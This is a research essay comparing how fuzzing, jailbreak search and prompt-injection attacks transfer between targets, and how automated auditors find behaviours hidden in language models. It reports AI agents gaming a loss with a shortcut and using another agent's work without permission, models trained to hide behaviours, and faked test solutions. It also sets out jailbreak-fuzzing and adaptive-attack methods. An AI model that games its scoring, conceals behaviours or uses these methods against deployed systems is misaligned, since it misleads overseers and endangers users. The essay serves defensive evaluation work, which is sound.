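Fuzzing is a method of finding bugs in ordinary software. Testers run the same procedure again on every program, without the learned weights that a trained attacker applies to each new target. Fuzzing dates from 1990, so there is a long record of which parts of such a search transfer.

### The fuzzing loop

A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to see whether any of them makes it crash or misbehave. The usual loop has five steps:

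1. Start with a pool of inputs, called seeds, such as a few valid image files for an image viewer.
2. Pick an input from the pool and mutate it, for example by changing some of its bytes.
3. Run the program on the new input and record which parts of the code it executes.
4. Report any crash. If the input reached new code, add it to the pool, and otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Fuzzers usually measure code coverage in edges, which are jumps from one block of code to another.

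For example, a program might check its input one letter at a time, stop at the first wrong letter, and crash only on "BUG". The seed is "AAA", and each mutation replaces one random letter with a random capital. It takes 78 attempts on average to produce "BAA" (3 positions × 26 letters). That input passes the first check and reaches new code, so the fuzzer keeps it even though it doesn't crash the program. If the fuzzer always mutates its newest input, it needs another 78 attempts on average for "BUA" and 78 more for "BUG", or 234 in total. Guessing all three letters at random would take 17,576 attempts on average.

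### What depends on the program

The fuzzing loop works on almost any program because it needs only a record of which code ran and whether the program crashed. AFL, a widely used fuzzer, applies the same simple byte changes to every program's inputs.

The seeds and mutations are less general. A PDF reader needs PDF files as seeds, and random byte changes to a C program hardly ever leave something a compiler will accept. Developers have therefore written fuzzers for particular languages. Csmith, which generates C programs to test compilers, has more than 80,000 lines of code. *Fuzz4All* (Xia, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2023) notes that Csmith still found no new bugs in the latest versions of two major compilers in a six-month test. Like a well-known jailbreak, a fixed way of generating inputs can stop working once developers have fixed the bugs it finds.

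The best mutation schedule also varies between programs. In *NEUZZ*, She, Pei and colleagues (2018) tuned how many bytes their fuzzer changed at a time. One setting worked best on two programs and another on two others, although the difference was small.

### Learning which bytes to change

NEUZZ replaces AFL's random choice of which bytes to change with a learned one. A program's behaviour changes abruptly when an input passes or fails a check, so it has no useful gradient. Dongdong She and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict from an input's bytes which edges the program would execute. The network's output changes smoothly, so the fuzzer can calculate which bytes most affect an edge and concentrate on those. Papernot and colleagues had used substitute models in much the same way to attack image classifiers.

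NEUZZ's method is general, but each network is specific to one program. NEUZZ trains the network on inputs from an hour of running AFL and updates it as the search continues.

She and her colleagues tested NEUZZ on ten programs for 24 hours each. It found more new edges than AFL on all ten, from 376 against 374 on the small program zlib to 1,022 against 94 on libjpeg, which processes images. These counts exclude edges found in the initial hour of AFL, which makes the ratios larger. On readelf, which displays the contents of Linux program files, NEUZZ found 4,942 new edges and AFL found 746, a ratio of 6.6. Adding the 4,490 edges from the first hour to both counts reduces the ratio to 1.8.

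### Moving inputs and learned layers between programs

*MTFuzz* (2020) extended this approach with a network that learns three related tasks. It predicts which edges an input reaches, how close the input came to an unexplored branch, and in what context the program reached each edge. The tasks share a layer that encodes the input. If this layer describes the file format and not just one program's response to it, it should be useful for other programs that read the same format.

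The transfer tests used three programs that read Linux program files (nm, size and readelf) and two that read XML, a text format for structured data. The researchers fuzzed a source program for an hour and measured how many new edges the resulting inputs reached in a target program. In a second test, they also transferred the shared layer and continued fuzzing the target. The table shows four of the eight pairs.

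| Source and target | Edges from inputs alone | Edges from inputs, shared layer and more fuzzing | Edges from fuzzing the target directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| nm to readelf | 2,575 | 3,329 | 5,153 |
| readelf to nm | 112 | 185 | 668 |
| libxml2 to xmlwf | 304 | 312 | 629 |
| xmlwf to libxml2 | 298 | 381 | 891 |

The inputs made for one program sometimes carried over well to another. Those made for nm reached half as many edges in readelf as fuzzing readelf directly did, and about ten times as many as AFL's inputs from nm. From readelf to nm, only a sixth carried over.

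The evidence for the shared layer is weaker, because the second test added both the layer and more fuzzing. Starting with the same inputs but a newly trained layer would show how much the old layer contributed. In the test from libxml2 to xmlwf, the layer and the extra fuzzing together gained only eight edges. The two programs in each pair also read the same file format, so the results do not show whether anything would transfer from a PDF reader to an image viewer.

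### Retests on more programs

To test whether the learned fuzzers keep their advantage on programs their developers had not used, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (*Evaluating and Improving Neural Program-Smoothing-based Fuzzing*, 2022) ran AFL, NEUZZ and MTFuzz five times on each of 28 programs. On average, NEUZZ found 10.5% more edges than AFL, and MTFuzz found 8.9% more. On individual programs, NEUZZ's result ranged from 31% below AFL's to 181% above it.

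The average combines very different results for old and new programs. Nine of the 28 programs came from the original coverage tests, and Wu and colleagues added the other 19.

| Programs | Average edges, AFL | Average edges, NEUZZ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 from the original tests | 15,621 | 26,081 | +67% |
| 19 added | 22,466 | 20,649 | −8% |
| All 28 | 20,265 | 22,395 | +10.5% |

NEUZZ beat AFL on all nine original programs but on only ten of the 19 new ones. Across the new programs, NEUZZ found fewer edges in total than AFL. One program, libsass, accounts for this deficit, because both fuzzers found far more edges in it than in any other (198,976 for AFL and 162,717 for NEUZZ). Without libsass, their totals on the new programs are almost equal.

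NEUZZ's developers chose its settings using four of the nine original programs, and five of the nine come from the same software package, so the settings may suit those programs better than others. Wu and colleagues give a different explanation, that learned guidance helps more on large programs. A small program has few edges, and the fuzzer soon wastes effort on branches it has already explored. But size can't be the whole explanation, because NEUZZ nearly doubled AFL's coverage on libjpeg, one of the smaller programs.

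Wu and colleagues also made NEUZZ concentrate on the bytes its network rated least important. Coverage fell from 22,395 to 20,724 edges, so the gradients were useful, but this reversed version still found slightly more edges than AFL. Replacing the network with more complex types made little difference. AFL's stage of purely random changes found 2.26 new edges per second, compared with 0.26 for NEUZZ. When the researchers improved NEUZZ's choice of edges and added random changes guided by the gradients, it found 43% more edges than before.

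In *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing*, Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller (2023) tested NEUZZ on 23 programs, with 30 runs each, and found that AFL covered more code on 20 of them. Standard fuzzers also almost always beat their improved version, Neuzz++.

NEUZZ's developers disputed these results. *When Revisiting is Wrong!* (She, Pei and colleagues, 2024) attributes them to bugs in the retest, including faulty initialisation, a crash, and mistakes in collecting the training data and the results. After the developers corrected these problems, NEUZZ outperformed AFL on the four programs they tried.

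If the bugs are as serious as the rebuttal describes, AFL's 20 wins out of 23 are unreliable. But four programs are too few to re-establish a general advantage for NEUZZ, and the bugs do not affect Wu and colleagues' earlier test. In that test, which is the best guide to transfer, NEUZZ won on about half of the programs that were new to it.

### One generator for six languages

For Fuzz4All, Xia and colleagues used StarCoder, a language model trained on code in more than 80 programming languages, to write test inputs instead of training a network on each program. The user supplies documentation for the system and a way to recognise a failure, such as a crash. GPT-4 condenses the documentation into several possible prompts, and Fuzz4All briefly tests them and keeps the one that produces the most valid inputs. StarCoder then writes inputs in a loop. Each time, it is given an earlier input as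 an example and told to write something new, alter the example, or write an equivalent program.

The researchers tested nine systems that take inputs in six languages. They measured line coverage rather than edge coverage on one system per language, over five 24-hour runs. The table compares Fuzz4All with the better of the specialised fuzzers tested on each system.

| System | Specialised fuzzer's coverage | Fuzz4All's coverage | Gain | Valid Fuzz4All inputs |
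|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCC (C) | 167,453 | 198,927 | 18.8% | 37% |
| G++ (C++) | 166,614 | 210,743 | 26.5% | 41% |
| CVC5 (logic formulas) | 46,174 | 57,674 | 24.9% | 48% |
| Go tools | 38,024 | 43,317 | 13.7% | 23% |
| javac (Java) | 10,285 | 16,552 | 60.9% | 49% |
| Qiskit (quantum computing) | 19,929 | 34,988 | 75.6% | 25% |

Fuzz4All covered more code on every system than the tools it was compared with, even though it wrote fewer inputs on average and more than half of its inputs were invalid. Xia and colleagues attribute the higher coverage to the variety of its programs. Some of the comparisons are uneven. The specialised tool for Java, for example, targets errors involving data types and was not designed to cover the whole compiler. But Fuzz4All also found 98 bugs across the nine systems, and developers confirmed 64 of them as previously unknown.

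Most of the generality came from StarCoder. In a shorter test with no initial prompt, the model's coverage in five of the languages was still 91% to 99% of what it achieved with the condensed documentation, but in C it was only 70%.

Documentation mattered much more for features recently added to a system. In ordinary runs on Qiskit, none of the inputs used any of three features the researchers checked, probably because the features were too new to be common in StarCoder's training data. When given documentation for one of the features, StarCoder used that feature in 55% to 76% of its inputs. A tester can therefore update the fuzzer for a new release by changing a document, whereas a Csmith user would have to write more code.

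### Attack policies in new network simulators

A fuzzer can be moved to a new program because it assumes little about the program. An agent trained to attack computer networks is harder to move because it learns in a simulator with its own way of describing machines and its own list of actions. In another simulator, the same number in the agent's input or output may mean something different.

Saika, Du and Piplai (2026), in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, tried to move such agents without retraining them. They trained a policy π, a rule for choosing actions, in a simulator called CyberWheel. In a new simulator with state s, the agent takes the action:

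a = ψ(π(φ(s)))

Here φ translates the new simulator's description of the network into a shared format, and ψ translates the policy's choice into a command that the new simulator accepts. The shared format is organised by the stages of an attack, from discovering machines to stealing data. The researchers wrote both translations by hand. They also trained an encoder, a small neural network that makes descriptions from the two simulators statistically similar.

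The table shows how often each version won, meaning that it achieved the simulator's attack goal.

| Version | CyberWheel (source) | NetSecGame | CyberBattleSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | Not reported | 0.2% | 0% |
| No alignment | 21.7% | 13.5% | Not reported |
| Alignment by hand | 99.1% | 47.4% | 0% |
| Alignment by hand, plus encoder | 60.5% | 45.2% | 100% |

On NetSecGame, the simulator more similar to CyberWheel, the hand-written translation accounted for the whole improvement. The encoder lowered the win rate on CyberWheel, the source, and left the rate on NetSecGame about the same, so the agent got no better at attacking the new network. The drop on CyberWheel narrowed the gap between source and target from 51.7 to 15.3 percentage points, which Saika and colleagues emphasise, and raised the ratio of target to source win rates from 0.48 to 0.75.

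The jump from 0% to 100% on CyberBattleSim is also hard to attribute to the encoder. The version without the encoder appears to have received the simulator's raw observations, adjusted only to the right length, while the version with it received the attack-stage format. The translation of actions also contributes to the result, for example by cycling through every available vulnerability at one stage. Passing random choices through the same translation would show how much the policy's skill contributed. The test covered only 20 episodes on a simple chain network.

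Transfer to realistic systems remains untested. NASim, the fourth environment in the study, can run attacks against virtual machines with real vulnerabilities. Saika and colleagues compared how often different policies used each type of action in NASim. The transferred policies were closer to a policy developed for NASim than the original policy was, but full results were left to future work. Similar action frequencies don't guarantee a successful attack, because a policy could use the right mix of actions in the wrong order.

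### Mutating jailbreak templates

*GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) adapts AFL's loop to language models. The seeds are human-written jailbreak templates with a placeholder for the harmful request. The program selects a template, has a language model reword or extend it, inserts a request and sends the result to the target. A judge model classifies the reply. The program adds the new template to the pool if the attack succeeded and discards it otherwise.

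One way to select templates gives each a score:

score = r̄ + c√(2 ln N / (n + 1))

Here r̄ is the template's average reward, n is how many times the program has selected it, N is the total number of rounds, and c sets the weight on exploration. With N = 100 and c = 0.5, a template with an average reward of 0.6 after 39 selections scores 0.84. One with an average of 0.2 after three selections scores 0.96, so the program tries it next. The program can still get stuck on variants of one early success, so Yu and colleagues developed a version of the rule that explores more widely.

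The loop was partly a response to model updates. One template worked on an early version of GPT-3.5 but failed after OpenAI updated the model. Adding text to the beginning of the template made it work on both versions.

Yu and colleagues also tested their generated templates on models they had not used in the search. The success rates were 61% on Google's Bard, 90% on Claude 2 and 95% on PaLM 2. Zou and colleagues' suffixes had almost never worked on Claude 2, although the two studies used different requests and ways of judging success.

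These results apply to the defences of 2023. In Xu and colleagues' 2026 comparison, reused GPTFuzzer prompts had an average success rate of only 8% on newer open models, though a new search on the same models might do better. Attack methods designed for such new searches have since become much more varied.

### What replaces code coverage

A language model performs almost the same sequence of calculations whether it refuses a request or complies, so code coverage barely differs between a failed jailbreak and a successful one. GPTFuzzer uses the judge's verdict instead, which is closer to the tester's goal but provides much less information than coverage does for ordinary programs.

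In the "BUG" example, this would be like keeping only inputs that crash the program. The fuzzer would discard "BAA" and "BUA", and mutating "AAA" one letter at a time would never produce "BUG". GPTFuzzer starts with templates that may already be close to working, which lessens the problem. But if a well-defended model refuses every variant, the pool never changes and every template has the same average reward of zero. Trained attackers have the same cold-start problem.

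Other signals can give partial credit. PAIR uses a judge's graded score, and GCG uses the probability that the model will begin its answer by complying. With access to the weights, a tester could also measure how much a prompt reduces activation along the refusal direction. All of these measure progress toward a goal the tester has already chosen. Coverage also rewards inputs just for being new, which is how a fuzzer finds bugs nobody was looking for. Li and colleagues' penalty for familiar prompts encourages variety, but two prompts that look different may exploit the same weakness.

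Testers can also use coverage to list the code they have not yet reached. The list is an imperfect guide, since a program can execute a faulty line many times without crashing, but testers of language models have no comparable list of untested behaviours. Failed transfer between models is therefore also harder to interpret. In the MTFuzz tests, coverage could show that inputs from one program reached a sixth or a half as much of another, even when they found no bugs. If a jailbreak search succeeds on one model but never on the next, the zero success rate does not show how close it came.

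## Attack algorithms that are rerun on each new model

Many attack algorithms for language models are general searches, much like fuzzers. Such an algorithm, M, takes a model and a goal and produces an attack input x:

x = M(model, goal)

A tester who replays an old attack takes M(A, goal), the attack that search method M found on the source model A, and sends it to the target model B. To test the method itself, the tester runs M on B from scratch to compute M(B, goal). The method has transferred if it finds attacks on B about as well as it did on A, or if it still beats rival methods with the same budget.

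### What a fresh run needs

The search has to measure its progress on the target model, so the tester needs access to that model. Methods like GCG need the model's weights, while PAIR and TAP need only its replies. Each run also requires a new set of queries. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that GCG typically takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce one short suffix.

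Rerunning the search adapts the attack to the current target model. An old attack input may fail because the developer has removed the weakness it relied on, perhaps by training on that input. A new run can find a new wording or a different weakness.

### Old attacks and new searches on Gemini

Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried both approaches in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). They used several search methods to produce prompt injections and trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore them. They then replayed 1,799 prompts containing injections developed on Gemini 2.0. These succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 but only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5.

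Three of the methods were run again on Gemini 2.5. TAP and Actor Critic write attacks in ordinary language, while Beam Search looks for strings of odd tokens. Each attack was meant to make the model leak a passport number through an email or calendar tool.

| Method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
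| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

TAP needed 2,160 queries to find its attack in each of the Gemini 2.5 tests. Gemini 2.5 had been trained on injections derived from TAP's output, yet a new TAP run still succeeded 94.6% of the time with the calendar tool. Neither the calendar tool nor the tools in the replayed prompts were in the training data, so unfamiliar tools cannot explain why the new search did so much better than the replayed prompts.

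The comparison still exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the 18% is an average over a large set of prompts, while the table gives the best attack that each method found. Beam Search also shows that a method can stop working even when testers rerun it.

TAP performed more evenly across the three Anthropic models in Franco's study, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*. The models often returned no text, which cannot count as a success. Among attempts that got a reply, TAP succeeded 10.1% of the time on Opus 4.8, 9.7% on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1. PAP, which uses no feedback, ranged from 0.7% to 9.5%.

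Feedback may help TAP adjust to each model's defences, but TAP also tries more prompts per request. About half of its successes on the two Fable models came in the first of three rounds, before it had much feedback to use.

### Training search methods on random text

*Claudini* (2026) tested whether AI agents could improve gradient-based search methods in the GCG family in ways that carry over to other models. The main agent, Claude Opus 4.6, started with 33 published methods, their results, and a program that scored any new method under a fixed compute budget. It wrote a new method, ran it, studied the score and tried again.

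The agent ran 100 experiments on three small models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, and moved to the next model when progress stalled. In each experiment, the method had to find 15 tokens that made the model output a particular sequence of ten random tokens. The prompt contained no request or other text. The score was the same kind of loss that GCG minimises.

Random target sequences help separate how well an optimiser searches from tricks that suit one task. In a jailbreak test, a method might do well because it exploits the meaning of the request or the usual wording of compliant replies, an advantage that could disappear in a prompt-injection test. A random sequence has no meaning or pattern to exploit, so a method has to search well to succeed.

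GPT-5.5, another of the agents tested, produced a method that started with the target text already in the input, which was possible because the input was longer than the target. The method had the lowest loss on new random targets, 0.04, but later did worse than a tuned published method on a real prompt-injection task. The researchers told the agent to stop using this shortcut and left the result out of their main comparison.

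### Comparison with ordinary tuning

An attack method has settings, called hyperparameters, such as the step size and how often to restart. Developers often tune these automatically. The researchers used Optuna, a standard tuning program, to try 100 combinations of settings for each of the 25 best published methods on Qwen-2.5-7B. The table shows the loss on that model (lower is better) for the random targets used in development and for new ones.

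| Method | Development targets | New targets |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest published method, default settings | 3.78 | 4.02 |
| The same method after tuning | 1.70 | 2.45 |
| Best method from GLM-5.1 | 1.89 | 3.64 |
| Best method from GPT-5.5, without the shortcut | 1.06 | 2.10 |
| Best method from Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Best method from Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 |

Ordinary tuning overfitted to the development targets, where the loss kept falling after it had stopped improving on new targets. Claude beat the best tuned method by its sixth experiment, and its later gains also held on new targets.

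Methods developed by agents did not always transfer better than the tuned method. Those from GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 had larger gaps between development and new targets, and GLM-5.1's did worse than the tuned method on both sets of targets. The comparison also favours Claude in one respect, because Claude developed its methods on three models while Optuna used only one.

### The test on a 70B model

The researchers then ran the best methods on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a much larger model trained to resist prompt injection. To build it, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025, *Meta-SecAlign*) planted unrelated instructions in the data that accompanied users' requests, then trained Llama-3.3-70B to prefer answering the user over following them. The planted instructions were simple and fixed, and no optimiser had refined them.

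In the test, an attack succeeded if it made the model output one fixed word instead of following the user's instruction. The first two results below come from Chen and colleagues and the last two from *Claudini*. Both studies drew instructions from the same collection, but they may have used different numbers of instructions and different compute budgets.

| Attack on Meta-SecAlign-70B | Success rate |
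|---|---|
| Fixed injections | 0.5% |
| GCG | 47.1% |
| Best published method after tuning | 82% |
| Best methods from Claude and Kimi | 100% |

The *Claudini* test used 50 instructions, so the difference between 82% and 100% is nine instructions. The agents' methods also did best on the 8B version of the model, where Kimi's reached 92% and Claude's 84%. No agent had worked on either version or on prompt injection, so the improved search methods carried over to a new task and a far larger, specially defended model.

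One of the three source models, Llama 2, came from the same developer as the target and was an earlier generation of the same family, although *Claudini* describes the target as unrelated to the source models. The goal, making the model output a word, was also easier than many real ones, such as getting an agent to carry out several harmful actions. Because the methods need gradients, an outsider cannot run them on a closed commercial model.

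### Where the agents' gains came from

Most of the progress came from combining parts of published methods and adjusting their settings. The few new ideas were mainly ways to get a stuck search moving again. Claude and Kimi independently arrived at the same central combination.

Both agents achieved much lower losses when they started with the full library of human-designed methods. Claude's best loss on the development targets was 0.12 with the full library and 2.12 with only GCG and internet access. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 1.06 and 6.03. An agent therefore may not do as well on a new kind of system for which people have published few attacks.

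The agents also needed supervision. During the run that started with only GCG, GPT-5.5 found another agent's work on the shared computers and tried to build on it. The researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point.

### Why defences need adaptive tests

Claude's methods broke a model that had resisted almost every fixed injection. Security researchers have long warned that a defence can resist fixed attacks and still fail against attacks designed for it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how it works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) adds that even the best existing attacks may fail at their default settings, because their developers tuned them for earlier defences.

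Nasr and colleagues applied this principle to 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after testing fixed attacks or weak searches. Nasr and colleagues used gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search and human attackers, and allowed a large compute budget. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, including Meta-SecAlign. In a test where that model used software tools, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with a new search.

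Rerunning an attack algorithm automatically adapts its inputs to the new target, but a person can also adapt the algorithm to the defence. Nasr and colleagues tested this on MELON, a defence that detects prompt injections by running a model twice and comparing its actions. Their search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON. Giving the search a full description of the defence raised its success rate to 95%, eliminating most of the remaining failures.

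Human attackers still had an advantage. The automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, while in a competition with more than 500 people, at least one participant succeeded in each scenario. This compares one program with a crowd's combined efforts, so it does not mean that a typical person would beat the search.

The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks can be smaller. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several defences on Qwen3-4B. On average across the defences, the strongest fixed attack succeeded 21.7% of the time and the strongest adaptive attack 41.8%. Even this gap may be overstated, because they ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on only 40, which they had chosen for being vulnerable.

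The same researchers developed a defence that kept the success rate of each of six adaptive attacks below 10%. This is much better evidence of robustness than a low success rate for fixed attacks, although a different method or a larger budget might still break the defence.

### How much of the adaptation can be automated

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 defences for image and other classifiers in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), and concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". No single strategy would have worked on all 13. But Croce and Hein, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020), ran one set of four attacks on more than 50 image classifiers without changing any settings. In all but two cases, accuracy under attack was lower than the developers had reported. Croce and Hein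 proposed the set as a minimum test for every new defence.

AI agents have since taken on some of the tailoring. In *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), an agent broke 75% of the image defences written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research code. A stronger language model broke 21% of the real ones.

*Claudini* proposes requiring every new defence to withstand attacks developed by AI agents. Its 70B result supports this as a minimum requirement, but does not refute the 2020 conclusion. The researchers gave the agents a loss to minimise, and lowering it happened to be a good way to break Meta-SecAlign. Many of the 13 defences in 2020 were broken only after people realised that the existing loss was a poor guide to success and wrote a better one. The random-target experiment did not test whether agents can recognise and replace a poor loss.

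### What a suite of old attacks can show

Developers often test new models on a fixed suite of known attacks. This takes little effort, gives every model the same test and can reveal that an old weakness has returned. A successful attack shows a real vulnerability, provided the output was judged correctly, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that the model is robust, because the developer may have trained it to recognise those attacks.

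*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models with 11 known attacks. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.1% without an attack to 18.7% with one, but three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack, possibly because they refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. A new search might find attacks that don't look like jailbreaks. The benchmark's developers keep the exact attacks secret so that companies can't train on them, but the techniques come from public sources.

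A suite can also store search methods and rerun them on each model. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to turn 30 published attacks into working programs, in an average of 28 minutes each. The programs' success rates differed from the published ones by an average of 5.7 percentage points in either direction. Automating this work makes it easier to keep a suite current, although some of the 30 methods produce a single prompt without using the target's responses.

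Old attack inputs are still worth keeping alongside new searches. Shi and colleagues tested eight added defences on Gemini 2.0 with three search methods. In 8 of the 24 combinations of defence and search method, attacks developed on the undefended model worked better than attacks developed on the defended one. The researchers suspect that some defences make the target's feedback less useful to a search without removing the weakness. If so, replaying an old attack can expose a vulnerability that a new search misses.

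## Automated auditors searching for hidden behaviours

A search method such as TAP starts with a chosen goal, like making Gemini leak a passport number. An auditor may instead be given only a model and have to find out what, if anything, is wrong with it. The model might flatter its users, invent citations or favour one country's interests, perhaps only in certain conversations.

An auditor also needs more than the one harmful reply that makes a jailbreak succeed. The auditor has to correctly describe what the model tends to do and when, and a single strange reply may be a fluke or have several explanations. Li and colleagues' investigators can write prompts to elicit any behaviour someone describes, so they could help test an explanation once someone has thought of it.

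### One audit from hypothesis to report

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of a model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, was not told about this behaviour. It could chat with the model and use a tool that makes the model write the user's side of a conversation.

1. The auditor used the tool to collect many invented user messages. In some of them, the user claimed to work at Anthropic, a trace of the conversations the model had trained on.
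2. The auditor formed the hypothesis that the model treats such users differently.
3. It probed the model by posing as users from several AI companies and comparing the replies.
4. Only the supposed Anthropic researchers got special treatment, and the auditor reported this favouritism.

The auditor identified the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs with this tool, but rarely with chat alone. Without the comparison in the third step, praise for one user would have looked like ordinary flattery, and the auditor would have reported the wrong behaviour.

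### Anthropic's first auditing agents

In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced three automated auditors. The company tested the first on a game it had previously set for people, described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Researchers had trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the objective. It was a form of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the system that scores the model's answers. Three of the teams discovered the objective.

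The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its representations. In one example, it used the representations to hypothesise that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by chatting with the model. The agent won the game in 13% of single runs. Many runs failed because the agent fixated on an early idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

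If the runs were independent, just four of them would include at least one correct answer 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴). Pooling many runs should therefore have done better than 42%, unless the runs tended to fail together or the pooling step missed some correct answers.

Anthropic also used this game while developing the agent, so both rates may be too optimistic for other models. Searching the training data and inspecting the model's representations were key to winning, and an outsider auditing a commercial model usually can't do either.

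The second agent builds tests for a specified behaviour. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. The third agent holds hundreds of conversations in parallel and looks for anything concerning. It found seven of ten implanted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

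The 13% and 88% figures differ partly because the second agent knew what to look for. They also come from different target models, so they don't measure how much harder it is to find a behaviour than to test for one.

### AuditBench's 56 models

An agent that does well at finding one hidden objective may have learned only how to find that one. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 target models from Llama-3.3-70B. They implanted each of 14 behaviours in two ways, then trained the models in two ways not to reveal them (14 × 2 × 2 = 56). The behaviours include deferring to users who are wrong, opposing AI regulation and inserting messages about AI welfare into training data.

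The first way of implanting a behaviour was to train Llama on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it and 3,000 ordinary ones. The second was to train it on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which an AI assistant had shown the behaviour, after which Llama played that assistant.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that many of these models admitted the behaviour when questioned. Models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on conversations confessed on about 9%. The researchers therefore trained some copies to imitate replies with the confessions removed. They trained others with a method called KTO, which also penalises the original confessions. After KTO, the rates fell to about 2% and 1% respectively.

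Claude Haiku 4.5 audited each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. At the end of each audit, it submitted up to ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them matched the implanted behaviour. This scoring is generous, because an audit with one correct guess and nine wrong ones counts as a success. Every model had an implanted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often the auditor would report one in a model that has none.

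Three of the tools change how the auditor gets text from the model. Prefilling forces the model to begin its reply with chosen words, user sampling makes it write the user's next message, and text completion makes it continue a plain document. In the assisted versions, a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time and the tool returns all the results. Honesty steering changes the model's representations by adding a direction associated with honest answers.

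| Tools available in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations by Petri, another auditor | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

### Why useful tools did not always help the auditor

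Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the auditor, by running it on fixed inputs and checking whether its output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test did not improve the audits, a mismatch the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

One reason is that the auditor often made poor use of its tools. It never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it used prefilling, it often supplied an opening that the target model would probably have written anyway. The assisted versions avoid much of this problem by trying many inputs automatically.

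Tools can also distract the auditor. With Petri's summaries, it probed the model only about a third as often as with chat alone, and in half of those runs it tested ideas from the summaries, such as the model wanting to preserve itself. The summaries helped with some behaviours and hurt with others. The auditor found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Honesty steering made models admit to faults they did not have, and the auditor followed these false leads.

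The auditor did not always find the right explanation, even when it had good evidence. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing code that returned only the answers the tests expected. A tool for inspecting the model's representations pointed to competitive programming, but the auditor asked generic questions about coding and did not discover the behaviour. Another model became more excitable as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, yet the auditor mistook it for flattery.

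### How the target's training affects the audit

AuditBench is good evidence about transfer between differently trained targets because it varies the training but keeps the base model, behaviours and auditor the same. Averaged across the tools, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents and then to imitate replies without confessions, compared with 22.2% on models trained on conversations and with KTO.

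The success rate of assisted text completion, the best tool overall, depended heavily on how the target had learned its behaviour. It was 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups of models trained on documents, but the overall average of 58.0% implies a rate of only about 31% on models trained on conversations. Text completion has a model continue a document, so it is well suited to drawing out what the model learned from documents. A developer who tested it only on models trained on documents would greatly overestimate how well it works on others.

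Tools that inspect or change representations also transferred poorly. On the easiest group, they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on both groups trained with KTO they made the auditor slightly worse. On the hardest group, nine of the 12 tools reduced success, and none raised it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Some of this drop may come from how the researchers developed the tools, which they tuned on 12 models that had not gone through KTO. One of the main successes of the tools that inspect representations was finding the opposition to AI regulation, which was among the behaviours used for tuning.

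The results also come from a single base model and a fairly small auditor. A more capable auditor might use the same tools better, but the hardest targets gave little evidence to work with.

### Petri and Bloom

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, only exchanges messages with its target, so it can be used on any developer's models. The person running the audit describes a scenario, and an auditor model turns it into a long conversation, playing the user and inventing the results of any software tools the target tries to use. A judge model then scores the transcript. In its first tests, on 14 leading models, Petri found problems including deception, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*.

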